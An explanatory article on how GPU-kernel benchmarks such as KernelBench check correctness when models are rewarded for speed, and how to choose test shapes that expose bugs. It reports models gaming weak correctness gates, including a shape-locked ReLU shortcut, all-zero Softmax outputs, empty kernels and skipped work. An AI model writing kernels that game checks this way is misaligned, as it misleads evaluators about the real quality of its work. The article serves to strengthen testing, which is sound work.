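# Testing optimized GPU kernels across shapes, data types and edge cases when speed is rewarded

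## How does a speedup reward decide that a kernel is correct?

A GPU kernel is a function that runs across many parallel threads on a graphics processing unit (GPU). Programmers write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or in languages such as the Python-like Triton. A neural network runs as a long sequence of kernels for operations such as multiplying matrices, normalizing the results and applying activation functions. Since about 2025, AI companies and university groups have used language models to write kernels. Some train the models on a *speedup reward*, a score that grows with the running time of a trusted version divided by the running time of the model's kernel. A fast kernel is useless if its output is wrong, so the speedup counts only if the kernel first passes a *correctness gate*. In most systems, this gate compares the kernel's outputs with the trusted version's on a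 handful of random inputs. Research on how many wrong kernels pass such gates dates mostly from 2025 and 2026, and much of it consists of preprints with small samples.

### How a kernel divides its work

The program on the ordinary processor (the host) launches a kernel as a grid of blocks, with up to 1,024 threads per block in CUDA. All threads run the same code, and each computes its own number from its position in the grid and uses it to pick the output element it will fill. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) gives the plainest version of matrix multiplication. For an output of M rows and N columns, the host launches M × N / 1024 blocks, and each thread computes one element. The division drops any remainder, so the kernel is correct only when M × N is a multiple of 1,024. A 4096 × 4096 output gets exactly the 16,384 blocks it needs, but a 1000 ×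 1000 output gets 976 blocks, or 999,424 threads, and the last 576 elements never receive a value. Two lines of code fix this by rounding the number of blocks up and having each thread check that its number lies within the output before it writes.

Laboratories care how fast kernels run because they run them so often. According to *Racer* (2026), a study of kernel bugs, a few dozen operators account for nearly all the computation in a large language model, so speeding up one of them even slightly saves time whenever the model runs. People who can write fast kernels are also scarce. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step of Transformer models, appeared five years after the Transformer itself, and a version for NVIDIA's Hopper chips came two years after the chips. Writing kernels also suits reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying solutions and having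 them scored, because a program can do the scoring without a human. Cognition's *Kevin-32B* is one model trained this way.

### Shape, stride, dtype, distribution and edge case

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. This one has two rows and three columns:

```
1  -2   3
4   5  -6
```

The tensor's *shape* is (2, 3). Its *dtype* is the number format of its elements. In fp32, the usual 32-bit format, the six numbers take up 24 bytes. In the 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16, they take up 12 bytes but are less precise. The GPU stores the tensor in memory as a single line: 1, −2, 3, 4, 5, −6. The *stride* of a dimension is the number of elements to step along that line to move by one in that dimension. Moving down one row takes three steps and moving right one column takes one, so the strides are (3, 1).

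PyTorch can transpose this tensor without moving any data by changing the shape to (3, 2) and the strides to (1, 3). A tensor whose dimensions are reordered like this, or whose elements have gaps between them in memory (such as the first two columns alone), is *non-contiguous*. A kernel that simply reads memory in order will read the first row of the transposed tensor as 1, −2 instead of 1, 4.

The *input distribution* is the rule that produces the values in a test tensor. PyTorch's `torch.rand` draws them uniformly between 0 and 1, and `torch.randn` draws them from a bell curve centred on zero. A tensor from `torch.rand` can't contain the −2 or the −6 above, so a test that uses only `torch.rand` doesn't check how the kernel handles negative inputs.

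An *edge case* is an input at the limit of what a kernel must handle, such as an empty tensor, an infinity or a value close to the largest that the dtype can hold. If a kernel processes four elements at a time, its code for leftover elements runs only when the input size is not a multiple of four, so sizes 1, 3 and 5 are *boundary shapes* for that kernel. Triton's *Fused Softmax* tutorial checks its kernel against PyTorch on a 1,823 by 781 matrix, a size chosen to test the padding.

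### KernelBench

Most studies of model-written kernels use *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operators, such as a convolution or a loss function. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operators, which a good programmer would fuse into one kernel. Level 3 has 50 complete architectures, such as AlexNet and MiniGPT. Each task contains a PyTorch class called `Model` and functions that fix the shape and dtype of its inputs. The language model reads this code and returns a class called `ModelNew`, which must do the same computation with its own kernels. `Model` is the *reference implementation*, and its output defines the right answer.

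The benchmark's score is the share of tasks on which the kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as the reference:

fast_p = (1/N) · Σ 1(correct_i and speedup_i > p)

The function 1(…) equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise, so an incorrect kernel contributes nothing however fast it runs. The simplest speedup reward applies the same rule to a single kernel, giving zero if the kernel fails the correctness gate and the speedup if it passes.

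In February 2025 the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks, and many of their kernels failed to compile or returned wrong values. But in *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models five attempts at each task, and GPT-5.5 produced at least one passing kernel for 99% of Level 1. Their gate was stricter than the original. Martínez and Sorensen observe that researchers now focus less on whether models can write kernels and more on how fast the kernels run. When nearly every task has a passing kernel, most of the difference between two scores comes from speed.

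### One evaluation, in order

The harness (the program that runs the evaluation) first fills tensors of the task's fixed shape with random values. It runs the reference on this input and keeps the output, then runs the model's kernel on the same input and compares the two outputs element by element. The order matters because, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) warns, a program that runs second could retrieve the reference's result instead of computing its own.

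Engineers call this procedure *differential testing*, and *Racer* describes it as the de facto check for GPU kernels in general, whoever writes them. It cannot demand exact equality. PyTorch's documentation warns that different backends may add numbers in a different order or accumulate them at a different precision, so two correct implementations can disagree in the last digits. The harness therefore accepts a small difference, the *tolerance*. For a kernel's number x and the reference's number y, the usual rule is

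|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|

where atol is an absolute allowance and rtol a relative one. The reference and this rule together make up the *oracle*, which decides whether an output is right.

KernelBench accepts a kernel only if every output element differs from the reference by no more than an absolute allowance plus a relative allowance times the size of the reference value. The first version set both allowances to 0.01. If the reference is 200 and the kernel returns 201, the difference is 1 and the limit is 0.01 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.01, so the element passes. If the reference is 0.005 and the kernel returns 0, the difference is 0.005 and the limit is 0.01005, so the element also passes, although the kernel has lost the whole value. The relative allowance makes up most of the limit for large values and the absolute allowance for small ones, so a zero passes wherever the reference is smaller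 than the absolute allowance. The benchmark's later code, which *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) quotes, cuts both allowances to 0.0001 for fp32 and keeps 0.01 for the 16-bit formats. Both elements above would then fail in fp32, but a zero in place of 0.00005 would still pass.

A speedup counts only if the kernel's output passes the correctness check. Ouyang and colleagues run the reference and the kernel three times each to warm up the GPU, then time 100 more runs of each and take the mean. If the reference takes 2 ms and the kernel takes 1 ms, the speedup is 2. The harness checks and times the kernel at a single shape, the *timed shape*, and never runs it at any other. Some harnesses test more broadly. *AutoKernel* (2026), for example, puts a kernel through five stages of tests, which include several sizes, before it measures speed.

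Accounts of KernelBench differ on how many inputs it draws. The KernelBench paper specifies five random inputs per task, all of one shape, for the original version (v0, February 2025). Stanford Scaling Intelligence's launch post, *KernelBench*, gives the same number and adds that users can raise it. Martínez and Sorensen, who worked with the revised v0.1, describe a single uniform draw for the Softmax task, with no change of seed. The accounts may differ because the count is a setting, but this is unconfirmed.

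To check whether five random inputs are enough, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty kernels passed on every input, nineteen gave wrong values on every input, and the rest failed to compile, crashed or returned the wrong shape. Since no kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, they concluded that five inputs strike a good balance between catching errors and saving time. The experiment supports that conclusion only for inputs of one shape from one distribution. It could not detect a kernel that fails only at another size, because all 100 inputs had the same size.

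Stanford Scaling Intelligence checked correctness only at the specified shapes because it wanted specialized kernels that a model could produce cheaply. A kernel tuned to one shape can run much faster than a general one.

### Why v0.1 made the problems larger

Dozens of tasks in the first version of KernelBench ran for only microseconds on an H100, a common data-centre GPU. In runs that short, launching a kernel can take longer than its computation, so a good kernel and a naive one take about the same time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the tensors in Levels 1 and 2, and shrank a few in tasks that ran too long, to bring each task's runtime to between 1 and 15 ms.

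| Task | Reference time before | Reference time in v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 ms | 3.81 ms |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 ms | 8.47 ms |
| ReLU | 0.013 ms | 6.97 ms |
| Sum of elements | 0.0148 ms | 5.41 ms |

The revision also repaired tasks whose answer hardly depended on the input. One example is the mean of a softmax, which rescales each row of numbers to sum to 1. The mean is the same whatever the row contains, so a kernel that returns a constant is correct.

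Each task uses one shape for both timing and checking, so the new sizes also changed the correctness test. Sakana AI's page of generated kernels lists an early version of the LogSoftmax task at 16 × 16,384, about 262,000 elements. The neighbouring Softmax task in v0.1 has 4,096 × 393,216, about 1.6 billion. A softmax row must sum to 1, so its 393,216 elements average about 0.0000025, far below the absolute tolerance even at its stricter setting.

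### What speed pressure does to a gap in the test

The harness times everything the kernel does but checks only its outputs on the sampled inputs. A kernel can therefore score higher by skipping any work it doesn't need to keep those outputs within tolerance. Suppose the reference takes 6.97 ms, as ReLU does in v0.1, and a complete kernel takes 5 ms, for a speedup of 1.4. A kernel that skips half the work might take 2.5 ms and score 2.8. If both pass the gate, training on the score pushes the model toward the second. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well.

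Differential testing misses bugs even in kernels that weren't produced by training with a speedup reward. *Racer* reports 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 production-quality libraries, in a field where nearly all kernels ship with differential tests. With a speedup reward, training also selects for mistakes that make kernels faster.

Comparing a kernel's measured time with the theoretical minimum for the hardware catches the largest omissions. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in bf16, which takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so any kernel timed at less than about 0.138 ms has not done all the work. Real kernels run slower than the theoretical peak, so one that skips a third of the work may still take longer than this minimum.

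Four kinds of kernel can pass at the timed shape and still differ from the reference elsewhere. An *honest bug* is a mistake that no test input triggers, such as the 576 unwritten elements at size 1000. A *partial kernel* omits some of the required output or steps, and the comparison fails to detect the omission. A *shape-specialized kernel* has one size built into its loop bounds or its memory and is correct at that size. A *shape-locked shortcut* recognizes the timed shape, skips the work there and computes correctly at every other shape. Zhang and colleagues recorded a 374-fold speedup for a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that did this. Adding a second test shape may well catch the honest bug, but it also rejects the specialized kernel, which KernelBench's designers meant to allow, and it cannot by itself catch the shortcut.

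## Which wrong kernels pass a test at one fixed shape?

In June 2026, Martínez and Sorensen, then at Microsoft Research, published an audit of wrong kernels that KernelBench v0.1 accepts. They reviewed generated kernels and re-ran suspicious ones on other inputs. They also took simple kernels they had checked by hand and planted mistakes, such as a loop that ends one element early, a sum that starts from the wrong value or a missing synchronization step. They describe only one task, Softmax, in detail and leave the full results to a later publication, so the audit shows what kinds of wrong kernel can pass but not how often they do.

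### Three wrong Softmax kernels

Softmax, which rescales each row to sum to 1, computes output element i of a row x as

y_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

so a row containing 0 and 1 becomes 0.27 and 0.73. In KernelBench this is problem 23 of Level 1, and v0.1 checks it on one 4,096 × 393,216 matrix of random values between 0 and 1, with both allowances at 0.0001.

One kernel that passed this check has a final loop that writes only half of the output positions. Another, in Triton, stores every value one position too far to the right. A third, in CUDA, is missing a barrier, an instruction that makes each thread in a block wait until all the others have reached the same point. Softmax kernels typically need one because each thread adds up part of the row before the threads combine their partial sums through shared memory. Without the barrier, a thread may read a partial sum that another thread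 hasn't finished writing, so the result depends on timing (a race).

To confirm that these were more than rounding differences, Martínez and Sorensen ran the half-written and shifted kernels on a smaller matrix, whose size they do not give. The half-written kernel differed from PyTorch by up to 0.00077 and the shifted kernel by up to 0.00065. Both errors are more than six times v0.1's tolerance, so the gate would have rejected them at the smaller size. But both are below 0.001, the fp32 tolerance that Zhang and colleagues use, so a smaller matrix alone might not have exposed the kernels under their rule.

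Martínez and Sorensen do not give an error for the kernel without a barrier. Racecheck, an NVIDIA tool that looks for races while a kernel runs, flagged it. But Racecheck covers only a block's shared memory. It also reported races in NVIDIA's own fast matrix-multiplication kernels, which suggests it raises false alarms on optimized code.

### Why an output of all zeros passes

Martínez and Sorensen also found that a kernel can skip the computation entirely and fill the output with zeros. They prove that it passes:

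1. Every input lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and e, about 2.718.
2. A row has 393,216 exponentials of at least 1 each, so their sum is at least 393,216.
3. No output can therefore exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007.
4. If the kernel writes zero, its error is the correct value itself, so the error is at most 0.000007. The harness accepts any error up to 0.0001.

The same limit explains why the half-written and shifted kernels pass. Any two numbers between 0 and 0.000007 differ by far less than 0.0001, so a kernel could shuffle the whole row and still pass. The test can also miss races. The exponentials in a row add up to about 676,000 on average, and a thread that read an incomplete sum would produce outputs that are too large. However, about 96% of the sum would have to be missing before the largest output failed the test.

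In a row of only 16 random values between 0 and 1, the exponentials add up to about 27.5. Suppose one element has the input 0.7 and its left-hand neighbour has 0.2. The shifted kernel stores the neighbour's value in place of the element's own.

| | Row of 16 | Row of 393,216 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output for the input 0.7 | 0.073 | 0.0000030 |
| Error if the kernel writes zero | 0.073 | 0.0000030 |
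| Error if the kernel writes the neighbour's value | 0.029 | 0.0000012 |
| Largest error the harness accepts | 0.00011 | 0.00010 |

Both wrong kernels fail on the short row by a factor of more than 200 and pass on the long one. Every correct output in a row of 16 is at least about 0.024, so an all-zero output fails there on every draw. On rows longer than about 27,200 elements, an all-zero output passes on every draw.

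Martínez and Sorensen add that zeros would fail on smaller arrays or with larger inputs, such as those between 0 and 10. They are right about smaller arrays, but inputs up to 10 are not large enough at this row length. The denominator grows along with the numerator, so the largest output rises only to about 10/393,216, or 0.000025, which is still within tolerance. By the same arithmetic, uniform inputs would have to reach about 40 before zeros failed.

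### How many planted mistakes get through

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, independently found that an all-zeros Softmax passes under KernelBench's older tolerance of 0.01, which is about four thousand times the average correct output. The largest error that passed was 39% of the correct value on a row of 64 elements and 2,500 times the correct value on a row of 393,216. With v0.1's tolerance, the figure for the longer row would be about 25 times. Drawing more inputs from the same distribution doesn't help, because every draw produces outputs of the same tiny size.

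Changing the kernel's output helps. Log-softmax performs the same computation as Softmax but returns the logarithm of each result, so 0.0000025 becomes about −12.9. Du and colleagues planted mistakes in kernels for both tasks, and the tolerance hid 28 of them in Softmax and 9 in log-softmax.

Their wider experiment covers 188 KernelBench problems. They wrote rules that each insert one small mistake into a correct CUDA kernel, such as a plus in place of a minus, and kept the 7,384 altered kernels that fail on at least one valid input. KernelBench's own test, which uses five random inputs, missed 1,248 of them (16.9%). It missed 10% of the mistakes on the median problem and between 40% and 73% on the worst ones, mainly transposed convolutions and operations that reduce many numbers to a few. Because the mistakes came from rules, the 16.9% measures the strength of the test, not how often language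 models write such kernels.

In *Measuring the Checker*, the benchmark's check accepted 58 (29%) of the 198 altered kernels that had lost a barrier and could fail on some input. Running a kernel more than once can expose many missing-barrier faults. In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) planted synchronization faults in Level 1 kernels and tested the 143 that still ran. They ran each kernel several times on the same input, delaying some threads in some runs, and compared the results bit for bit. The results differed for 92 kernels, including 90 that differed even without a delay. In 28 of the 51 kernels that the method missed, the race never changed the final output. But repetition can't expose the half-written kernel, the shifted kernel or the all-zeros kernel, because they give the same wrong answer every time.

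Tightening the tolerance on the same inputs catches only some of the kernels that a more demanding check rejects. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compares KernelBench's check with a more demanding one on 2,638 kernels. With a tolerance of 0.01, KernelBench accepted 1,487 kernels that the other check rejected. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it still accepted 1,263 such kernels. Some of them may well be correct on the benchmark's own inputs. For example, one that computes a normalization called RMSNorm returns "not a number" when an input is one million.

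### Wrong kernels from ordinary runs

Wrong kernels have also passed tests when nobody planted the mistake. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes one from the company's own evaluation of a kernel-writing agent on KernelBench. The agent combined a matrix multiplication, a dropout step and a Softmax into one kernel for an AMD MI300X chip. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of shared memory per block, 256 more than the chip allows. The software that launches kernels didn't reject the request, so the kernel used uninitialized memory and returned garbage in 0.020 ms, for a reported speedup of 104.89x. It passed because Softmax outputs sum to 1 across each row of 16,384, so a correct output is about 0.00006, far below the test's tolerance of 0.001.

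Wafer's engineers investigated only because the speedup looked impossible, and the kernel passed their re-test. They then added a check that runs a kernel several times and requires identical outputs. This caught the fault because the leftover memory contents changed between runs.

In the RESOLVE study, Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 Level 1 tasks and retry until every kernel passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the accepted kernels, for the activation functions ELU and Hardtanh, were empty. The researchers noticed when they counted memory accesses and found none. They don't know why the agent produced empty kernels. Both functions leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, so the kernels may have passed because the surrounding code returned its input.

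A test can also miss a mistake when the output is large compared with the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel that Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 wrote for a task called hinge loss. The task has a matrix of 32,768 × 32,768 predictions and a list of 32,768 targets, each 1 or −1. The reference multiplies each prediction by the target for its column, subtracts the result from 1, replaces negative results with zero and averages everything. Kimi's kernel uses the target for the row instead, so about half of the roughly one billion terms have the wrong sign in front of the prediction. For random inputs, both averages are near 1 and typically differ by only about 0.00001. On a 4 × 4 matrix they would typically differ by about 0.1.

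This kernel was 8.3 times as fast as the reference, and it also passed on the three input distributions that Zhang and colleagues added. A test can catch wrong kernels only if the correct output is large compared with the tolerance and changes noticeably when the inputs do. The Softmax task's output is too small, and the hinge loss moves by only about 0.003 from one random draw to the next.

### METR's filter

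METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, noticed the problem by early 2025, when it re-evaluated the first version of KernelBench. Stanford Scaling Intelligence reports that METR's quality filter removed 43 tasks. The filter removed tasks whose outputs lay within about 0.01 of zero, varied little between random seeds, were uniform along an axis of the tensor, or reduced algebraically to a constant. It also removed recurrent networks that carried their internal state from one call to the next.

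Researchers at Sakana AI turned similar criteria into numbers. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, applied them to Levels 1 and 2 of the first version. Each criterion identifies tasks on which a kernel could pass without doing the work:

| Reason to exclude a task | Threshold | Kernel that could pass |
|---|---|---|
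| Outputs are close to zero | All between −0.01 and 0.01 | One that writes zeros |
| Outputs barely vary across model and input seeds | Standard deviation below 0.01 | One that writes a stored answer |
| Outputs are nearly uniform along an axis | No number given | One that computes a single slice and copies it |
| The input barely affects the output | Variation below 0.01 across input seeds | One that ignores its input |

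Softmax, the Frobenius norm, the L1 norm and a task that multiplies many numbers together failed all four tests. Lange and colleagues also asked a language model to find tasks whose reference was needlessly slow. When they excluded every task flagged for either reason, the average speedup of their kernels fell from 3.13 to 1.49. Most of the excluded tasks were flagged only for a slow reference, so uninformative outputs alone can't explain the drop.

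One excluded task averages a convolution's output over its channels, leaving a single channel, and then applies Softmax across that channel. The Softmax of a single number is always 1. A generated kernel wrote the resulting constant everywhere and ran 123.6 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel is correct for the task as written, so no test input could have justified rejecting it.

### What v0.1 repaired and what it kept

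For v0.1, Stanford Scaling Intelligence replaced a task only if they saw no way to fix it. They kept some tasks that METR had flagged, including ones that reduce a large tensor to a few numbers or contain redundant operations, if the tasks reflected normal use, as in classification, or exercised a non-trivial edge case. They patched the others.

In Level 1, they corrected loss functions that summed instead of averaging and removed multiplications that shrank the outputs almost to zero. They replaced only two tasks, the product of many numbers and a cosine-similarity loss. A long product of numbers between 0 and 1 is so small that fp32 rounds it to zero.

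Many of the Level 2 faults came from operations that cancelled out, such as a Softmax after a global mean, or a layer that enlarged an image followed by one that shrank it. The fixes reordered these operations and restored missing layers. In Level 3, the fixes made recurrent networks take their internal state as an input and return it as an output, so that one call could no longer affect the next.

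Softmax stayed in the benchmark because it is a standard operation in classification, which fits the rule for keeping a task. Longer rows make its timing more reliable but also shrink its outputs. A harness can time the kernel on a long row and also check it on a short one, where the outputs are larger.

The repairs also missed three Level 2 tasks whose correct output is always zero. One normalizes by subtracting the mean of each group, then takes the mean of the result. Another reduces each row to one number, then subtracts the mean of that number, which is the number itself. The third replaces every positive value with zero, then every negative value with zero.

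Zhang and colleagues found these tasks by running all 250 references with three random seeds under each of four input distributions and looking for outputs that never changed. GPT-5.5 had recognized all three tasks and returned zeros, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235. They removed the tasks from their version of the benchmark because zeros are correct for any input and the speedups came from algebra rather than kernel writing.

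## Which test shapes expose bugs, and how are they generated?

Many bugs are in the code that a kernel runs on leftover elements when the data only partly fills the last block. KernelBench's Softmax row of 393,216 elements divides evenly into blocks of any power of two up to 131,072, so a kernel that uses one of those block sizes never runs that code during the test.

### A Softmax with an empty slot

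Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describes a softmax bug and lists it among the known mistakes that language models make when writing Triton. Suppose a kernel loads a row of three elements into a block of four slots. A mask marks the fourth slot as empty, and the programmer chooses the value that fills it. Softmax needs −∞, because exp(−∞) is 0 and the slot then adds nothing to the sum. The buggy kernel uses 0, so the empty slot adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum.

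If the three inputs are all 0, each exponential is 1, so the correct outputs are 1/3. The buggy kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 elements fills a block of 256, leaving no empty slot, so the same kernel returns the right answer. The next table assumes that every input is 0 and that the kernel rounds its block size up to the next power of two, as Triton programs often do.

| Row length | Block size | Empty slots | Correct output | Buggy output |
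|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| 256 | 256 | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| 1025 | 2048 | 1,023 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 |

The row of 1,025 has the most empty slots, and its outputs are half what they should be. But the error is only 0.0005, which would pass with a tolerance of 0.001, so a short row with a few empty slots is a better test. Large positive inputs also shrink the error. With three inputs of 5, the buggy kernel returns 0.3326 instead of 0.3333, because the extra 1 in the sum is small next to three exponentials of about 148 each.

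### Sizes that appear in real bug reports

Developers of GPU compilers look for bugs at similar sizes. Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection*, read 401 bug reports from eight open-source projects, including Triton and PyTorch. In 301 of them, the compiler had turned a valid program into faulty GPU code. They found that these bugs tend to appear only at particular shapes, layouts or values, especially near the block size and where the size doesn't divide evenly. The developers typically tried:

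- dimensions of size 1 and tensors with a single element;
- sizes around a multiple of the block, such as 31, 32 and 33, or 63, 64 and 65;
- prime numbers such as 17 and 29;
- very large sizes such as 65,537.

With a block of 32, a row of 31 leaves one slot empty, a row of 32 leaves none, and a row of 33 starts a second block with 31 empty slots. A row whose length is a prime larger than the block size always leaves its last block partly empty. A size of 65,537 is just past the range of a 16-bit counter, so it can expose an index that wraps around to zero.

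In one of the reports, a program written in NVIDIA's Warp framework returned NaN ("not a number") because its block size did not match the matrix size, and some threads read uninitialized memory. About 58% of the 301 bugs caused a crash, which any test at the right shape would catch. Another 36% produced wrong results or numerical faults, which a test catches only if it also checks the output.

These are compiler bugs, so a language model could write a correct kernel and still get wrong output at size 33. A correctness gate can't distinguish a compiler bug from a mistake in the kernel, but it should reject the output in both cases. Rathnasuriya and colleagues don't count how many bugs each size exposed, so their list shows which sizes developers try but not how well each one finds bugs.

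The number of rows can matter as well as their length. *KernelBench-M*, the dataset Du and colleagues released with their study of planted mistakes, includes a Softmax kernel with a missing barrier. KernelBench's own inputs did not expose the fault, but an input labelled "misaligned batch" did.

### From a schema to a test shape

Choosing sizes is easy for an operator with one input. Matrix multiplication has two, and their sizes must fit: a matrix of M rows and K columns can multiply only a matrix with K rows. Sarkar's testing tool, gpuemu, handles this with an *operator schema*, a short description that gives each dimension a name:

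A[M, K] · B[K, N] → output[M, N]

Because K appears in both inputs, the tool knows that the two sizes must agree. It then generates a test as follows.

1. The schema lists candidate sizes for each name, for example {1, 3, 7, 256, 1025}. Here 256 is an ordinary size and the other four are boundary shapes.
2. The tool draws one value for each name, say M = 3, K = 1025 and N = 7.
3. It creates A with shape (3, 1025) and B with shape (1025, 7), and fills them with random values.
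4. It runs the kernel and the reference on these inputs and compares the two outputs, which both have shape (3, 7).
5. If they disagree, it looks for a smaller shape at which they still disagree.

Naming the dimensions avoids generating many invalid shape combinations. If the tool drew all four sizes of a matrix multiplication separately from the five candidates, the two inputs would be compatible in only one case in five. For attention, which takes queries of shape (M, D) and keys and values each of shape (N, D), six separate draws would produce a valid combination only once in 125.

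All draws start from a master seed, so the same seed always gives the same shapes and values. Sarkar also stores the inputs of every failure and can replay them. A harness built this way could reproduce any failure even if it used a new seed in every evaluation so that a model never sees the same list of shapes twice.

If each of the three dimensions in a matrix multiplication has five candidate sizes, there are 125 possible shapes, and a test runs only some of them. If a bug appears at just one of the five values of K, thirty random draws would miss it about 0.1% of the time and eight draws about 17%. If the bug also needs one particular value of M, thirty draws would miss it 29% of the time and eight draws 72%. A few random shapes will therefore usually catch a bug that depends on one dimension but often miss one that depends on two.

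The last step, *shrinking*, helps the person or model that has to fix the kernel. A shrinking tool typically reduces one dimension, runs the kernel again, and keeps the smaller size if the kernel still fails. For the Softmax with the wrong fill value, gpuemu shrank the failing tensor to shape (1, 1, 3). This suggests that the failure depends on a row of three, and so on the empty slot. Sarkar also planted a bug in GELU, an activation function, by leaving out its factor of ½. That failure shrank to two elements, as expected, since a wrong formula fails at nearly any size.

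### Where the rules for valid shapes come from

Writing schemas by hand for PyTorch's hundreds of operators is a lot of work, so researchers who test deep-learning libraries have looked for ways to derive the rules automatically. ACETest (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) extracts them from the operators' C++ source code. Operators in PyTorch and TensorFlow check their inputs before computing anything and call an error-handling function when a check fails. ACETest starts at these error calls and works backwards through the code to find the checks. It then collects the paths through the checks that end without an error and turns each path into a set of conditions on the inputs. Z3, a constraint solver, finds values that meet the conditions, and ACETest fills in everything else at random.

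Shi and colleagues used this method to find 108 previously unknown bugs in the two libraries, and the developers confirmed 87 of them. However, ACETest checks only for crashes, so catching a kernel that returns wrong numbers would require comparing its outputs with a reference.

Some shape rules are hard to extract from source code. PyTorch can add two tensors of different shapes if they meet its *broadcasting* rule. Starting from the last dimension, each pair of sizes must be equal, or one must be 1 or missing. Shapes (5, 3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 1) meet the rule, but (3, 4) and (2, 4) don't. The code that checks this rule is in a loop several function calls deep, so a tool that follows every path soon has too many to handle. Naziri, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning*, report that ACETest found no constraints for PyTorch's absolute-value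 function.

Centaur, a tool by Naziri and colleagues, uses a language model to write the rules for valid inputs. The model reads an operator's documentation and proposes rules in a small formal grammar. Centaur then drops any rule that is broken by an input the operator is known to accept. A solver turns the remaining rules into descriptions of valid inputs, from which Centaur samples actual shapes and values. On PyTorch, 98.2% of the generated inputs were valid. Across PyTorch and TensorFlow, the three tools used for comparison scored 28 to 78 percentage points lower. Centaur found 26 new bugs, 18 of which the developers have confirmed.

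Some notations, such as *einsum*, already show which dimensions must match. Matrix multiplication is written "mk,kn->mn" in einsum, and the repeated k marks the shared dimension. *TENSURE* (2026), a tool that tests compilers for sparse tensors, creates small inputs whose sizes agree wherever the einsum formula requires it.

A model-written kernel replaces a PyTorch operation, so a harness can use that operation's rules to determine which shapes are valid, but not which are likely to expose a bug. Solvers usually return a single solution, and Centaur needs extra steps to make its inputs diverse. A kernel test would still have to add sizes around the block size.

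### Two studies of planted bugs

Sarkar measured how well generated shapes expose bugs in two preprints from June 2026. *The Correctness Illusion* uses 26 small kernels, 16 correct and 10 with a bug that Sarkar planted. Most are written in Triton, and a few are NumPy programs that stand in for GPU kernels. The reference computes each result on the CPU in 64-bit floating point (fp64) and rounds it to the format under test.

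Sarkar first ran 24 of the kernels on a consumer GPU, an RTX 3060, with 30 random cases for each kernel and number format. The test rejected all 9 wrong kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. After adding two kernels for flash attention, Sarkar repeated the test on five types of GPU, from the RTX 3060 to the H100. On all five, it rejected the 10 wrong kernels and accepted the 16 correct ones.

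A check at a single shape passed all nine of the wrong kernels in the original set, but this reflects the check's loose tolerance more than its use of one shape. The check must have been much looser than KernelBench's. GELU without its factor of ½ returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. KernelBench allows an error of about 0.018 there even at its older tolerance, so it would reject this kernel at the timed shape. Sarkar explains that the check missed such bugs partly because its tolerance was larger than the error they cause.

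*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) separates the effects better. It compares seven strategies for choosing inputs and runs each one eight times on each of the 26 kernels, for 1,456 runs in all. A strategy's *recall* is the share of its 80 runs on wrong kernels in which the test fails. Its false rejects are the failed runs among its 128 on correct kernels.

| Strategy | What it changes | Recall | False rejects |
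|---|---|---|---|
| Regular shapes | Sizes 128, 256 and 512 | 51 (64%) | 0 |
| Default mix | Regular and boundary sizes, values from −10 to 10 | 57 (71%) | 0 |
| fp32 only | Default mix in one format | 59 (74%) | 0 |
| fp16 only | Default mix in one format | 59 (74%) | 3 (2%) |
| Boundary shapes | Sizes 1, 3 and 7 | 62 (78%) | 0 |
| Injected values | Default shapes, with 5% of values replaced by NaN, ±∞ or 0 | 75 (94%) | 93 (73%) |
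| Adversarial values | Default shapes, with extreme values | 79 (99%) | 120 (94%) |

The adversarial strategy picks each value from one of five equally likely groups: zero, numbers close to the smallest the format can hold, numbers a tenth of the largest it can hold, numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and infinities or NaN. A correct kernel that receives NaN should usually return NaN. Sarkar's check counts any NaN in the output as a failure, even if the reference returned NaN in the same place, so it rejected correct kernels in 94% of runs. Treating matching NaNs as agreement would remove these false rejects.

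The same fault makes the 99% recall almost meaningless. If correct kernels fail 94% of the time because of the inputs, wrong kernels should fail about 75 of their 80 runs for the same reason, even if the test detected no planted bugs. They failed 79. Sarkar acknowledges that the study can't separate the two causes of failure. The preprint recommends using boundary shapes as the pass-or-fail gate and running extreme values only on kernels that have already failed that gate or are under human review.

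### Which bugs depended on shape

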